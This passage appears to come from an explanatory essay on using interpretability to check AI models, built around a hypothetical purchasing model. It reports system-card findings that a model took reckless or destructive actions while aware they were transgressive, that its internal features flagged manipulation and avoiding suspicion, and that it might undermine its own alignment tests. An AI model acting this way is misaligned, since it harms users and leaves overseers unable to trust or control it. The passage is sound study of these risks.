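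Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained new models designed to have simple circuits. This matters less for distillation, since the developer is training a new student anyway. But Gao doesn't expect this method itself to scale to the most advanced models.

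Gao also admits that every existing technique scores zero on his field's strictest measures of understanding. He thinks this shows that researchers have a clear way to measure progress. A developer who has to approve a student today can conclude only that no current method comes close to a complete explanation.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding was possible, because no person could hold all the detail of an advanced model in mind. The commenter argued that even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. A guarantee that the purchasing student never favours the mayor's district would face the same problem. The commenter added that when researchers disable one component of a model, others often compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The commenter saw little reason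 to call the goal ambitious if it is only to get more reliable answers, but supported much of the research because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further, arguing that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that under the practical approach, research on internals has to compete with methods that ignore them and take fewer resources, so the work that survives is whatever improves a score, whether or not it produces understanding. A reader of the DeepMind post worried that choosing projects for their expected benefits discourages major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted where their work would lead.

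According to *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the dispute continues because the field has never agreed on what would count as success. That depends partly on the purpose of the check. A developer who wants to find more faults before release can use any method that raises the detection rate, but showing that a student behaves acceptably on every possible input requires something much closer to Gao's goal.

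Neither side claims such a guarantee is available today. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Barez and colleagues rate practical methods as highly scalable but only moderately robust to a deceptive model, and the ambitious approach as more robust but less scalable. Training one detailed kind of replacement model for a network with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of processor hours.

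Their survey also describes how researchers have had to revise explanations of very small networks. In 2023, one team proposed an account of how networks trained on group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic, compute their answers. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. An explanation of a purchasing student could pass every available test and still need the same kind of revision, so the survey recommends using interpretability alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards.

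### Internal evidence in Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic includes evidence from its models' internals in its system cards, the assessments it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale in reinforcement learning transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of this work, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Researchers used gradients to estimate which of the autoencoder's features influenced the model's behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

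In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them.

A similar finding would help in checking the purchasing student. A checker may be unable to tell from the student's decisions alone whether it overlooked a missing certificate or noticed and accepted the bid anyway. Signs that it noticed make an honest mistake less likely, but they don't show what the student was trying to achieve.

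In another risk assessment, Anthropic relies only partly on interpretability to argue that a model couldn't have undermined its alignment tests. "Exploratory interpretability investigations" is one of seven headings under that claim. The others include exercises with models deliberately given faults and the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

The June card put the overall alignment risk at "very low", after Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had said "low". In its card for the next versions, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

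These findings concern whether a model misbehaves and whether it knows it is doing so, and none of them is a direct measure of faithfulness to an overseer. Testing that would require naming the overseer, choosing a standard and comparing the agent with the overseer by that standard. Barez and colleagues list six safety applications for interpretability and related methods, and this comparison isn't among them. The closest is testing whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation, which compares the model with itself.
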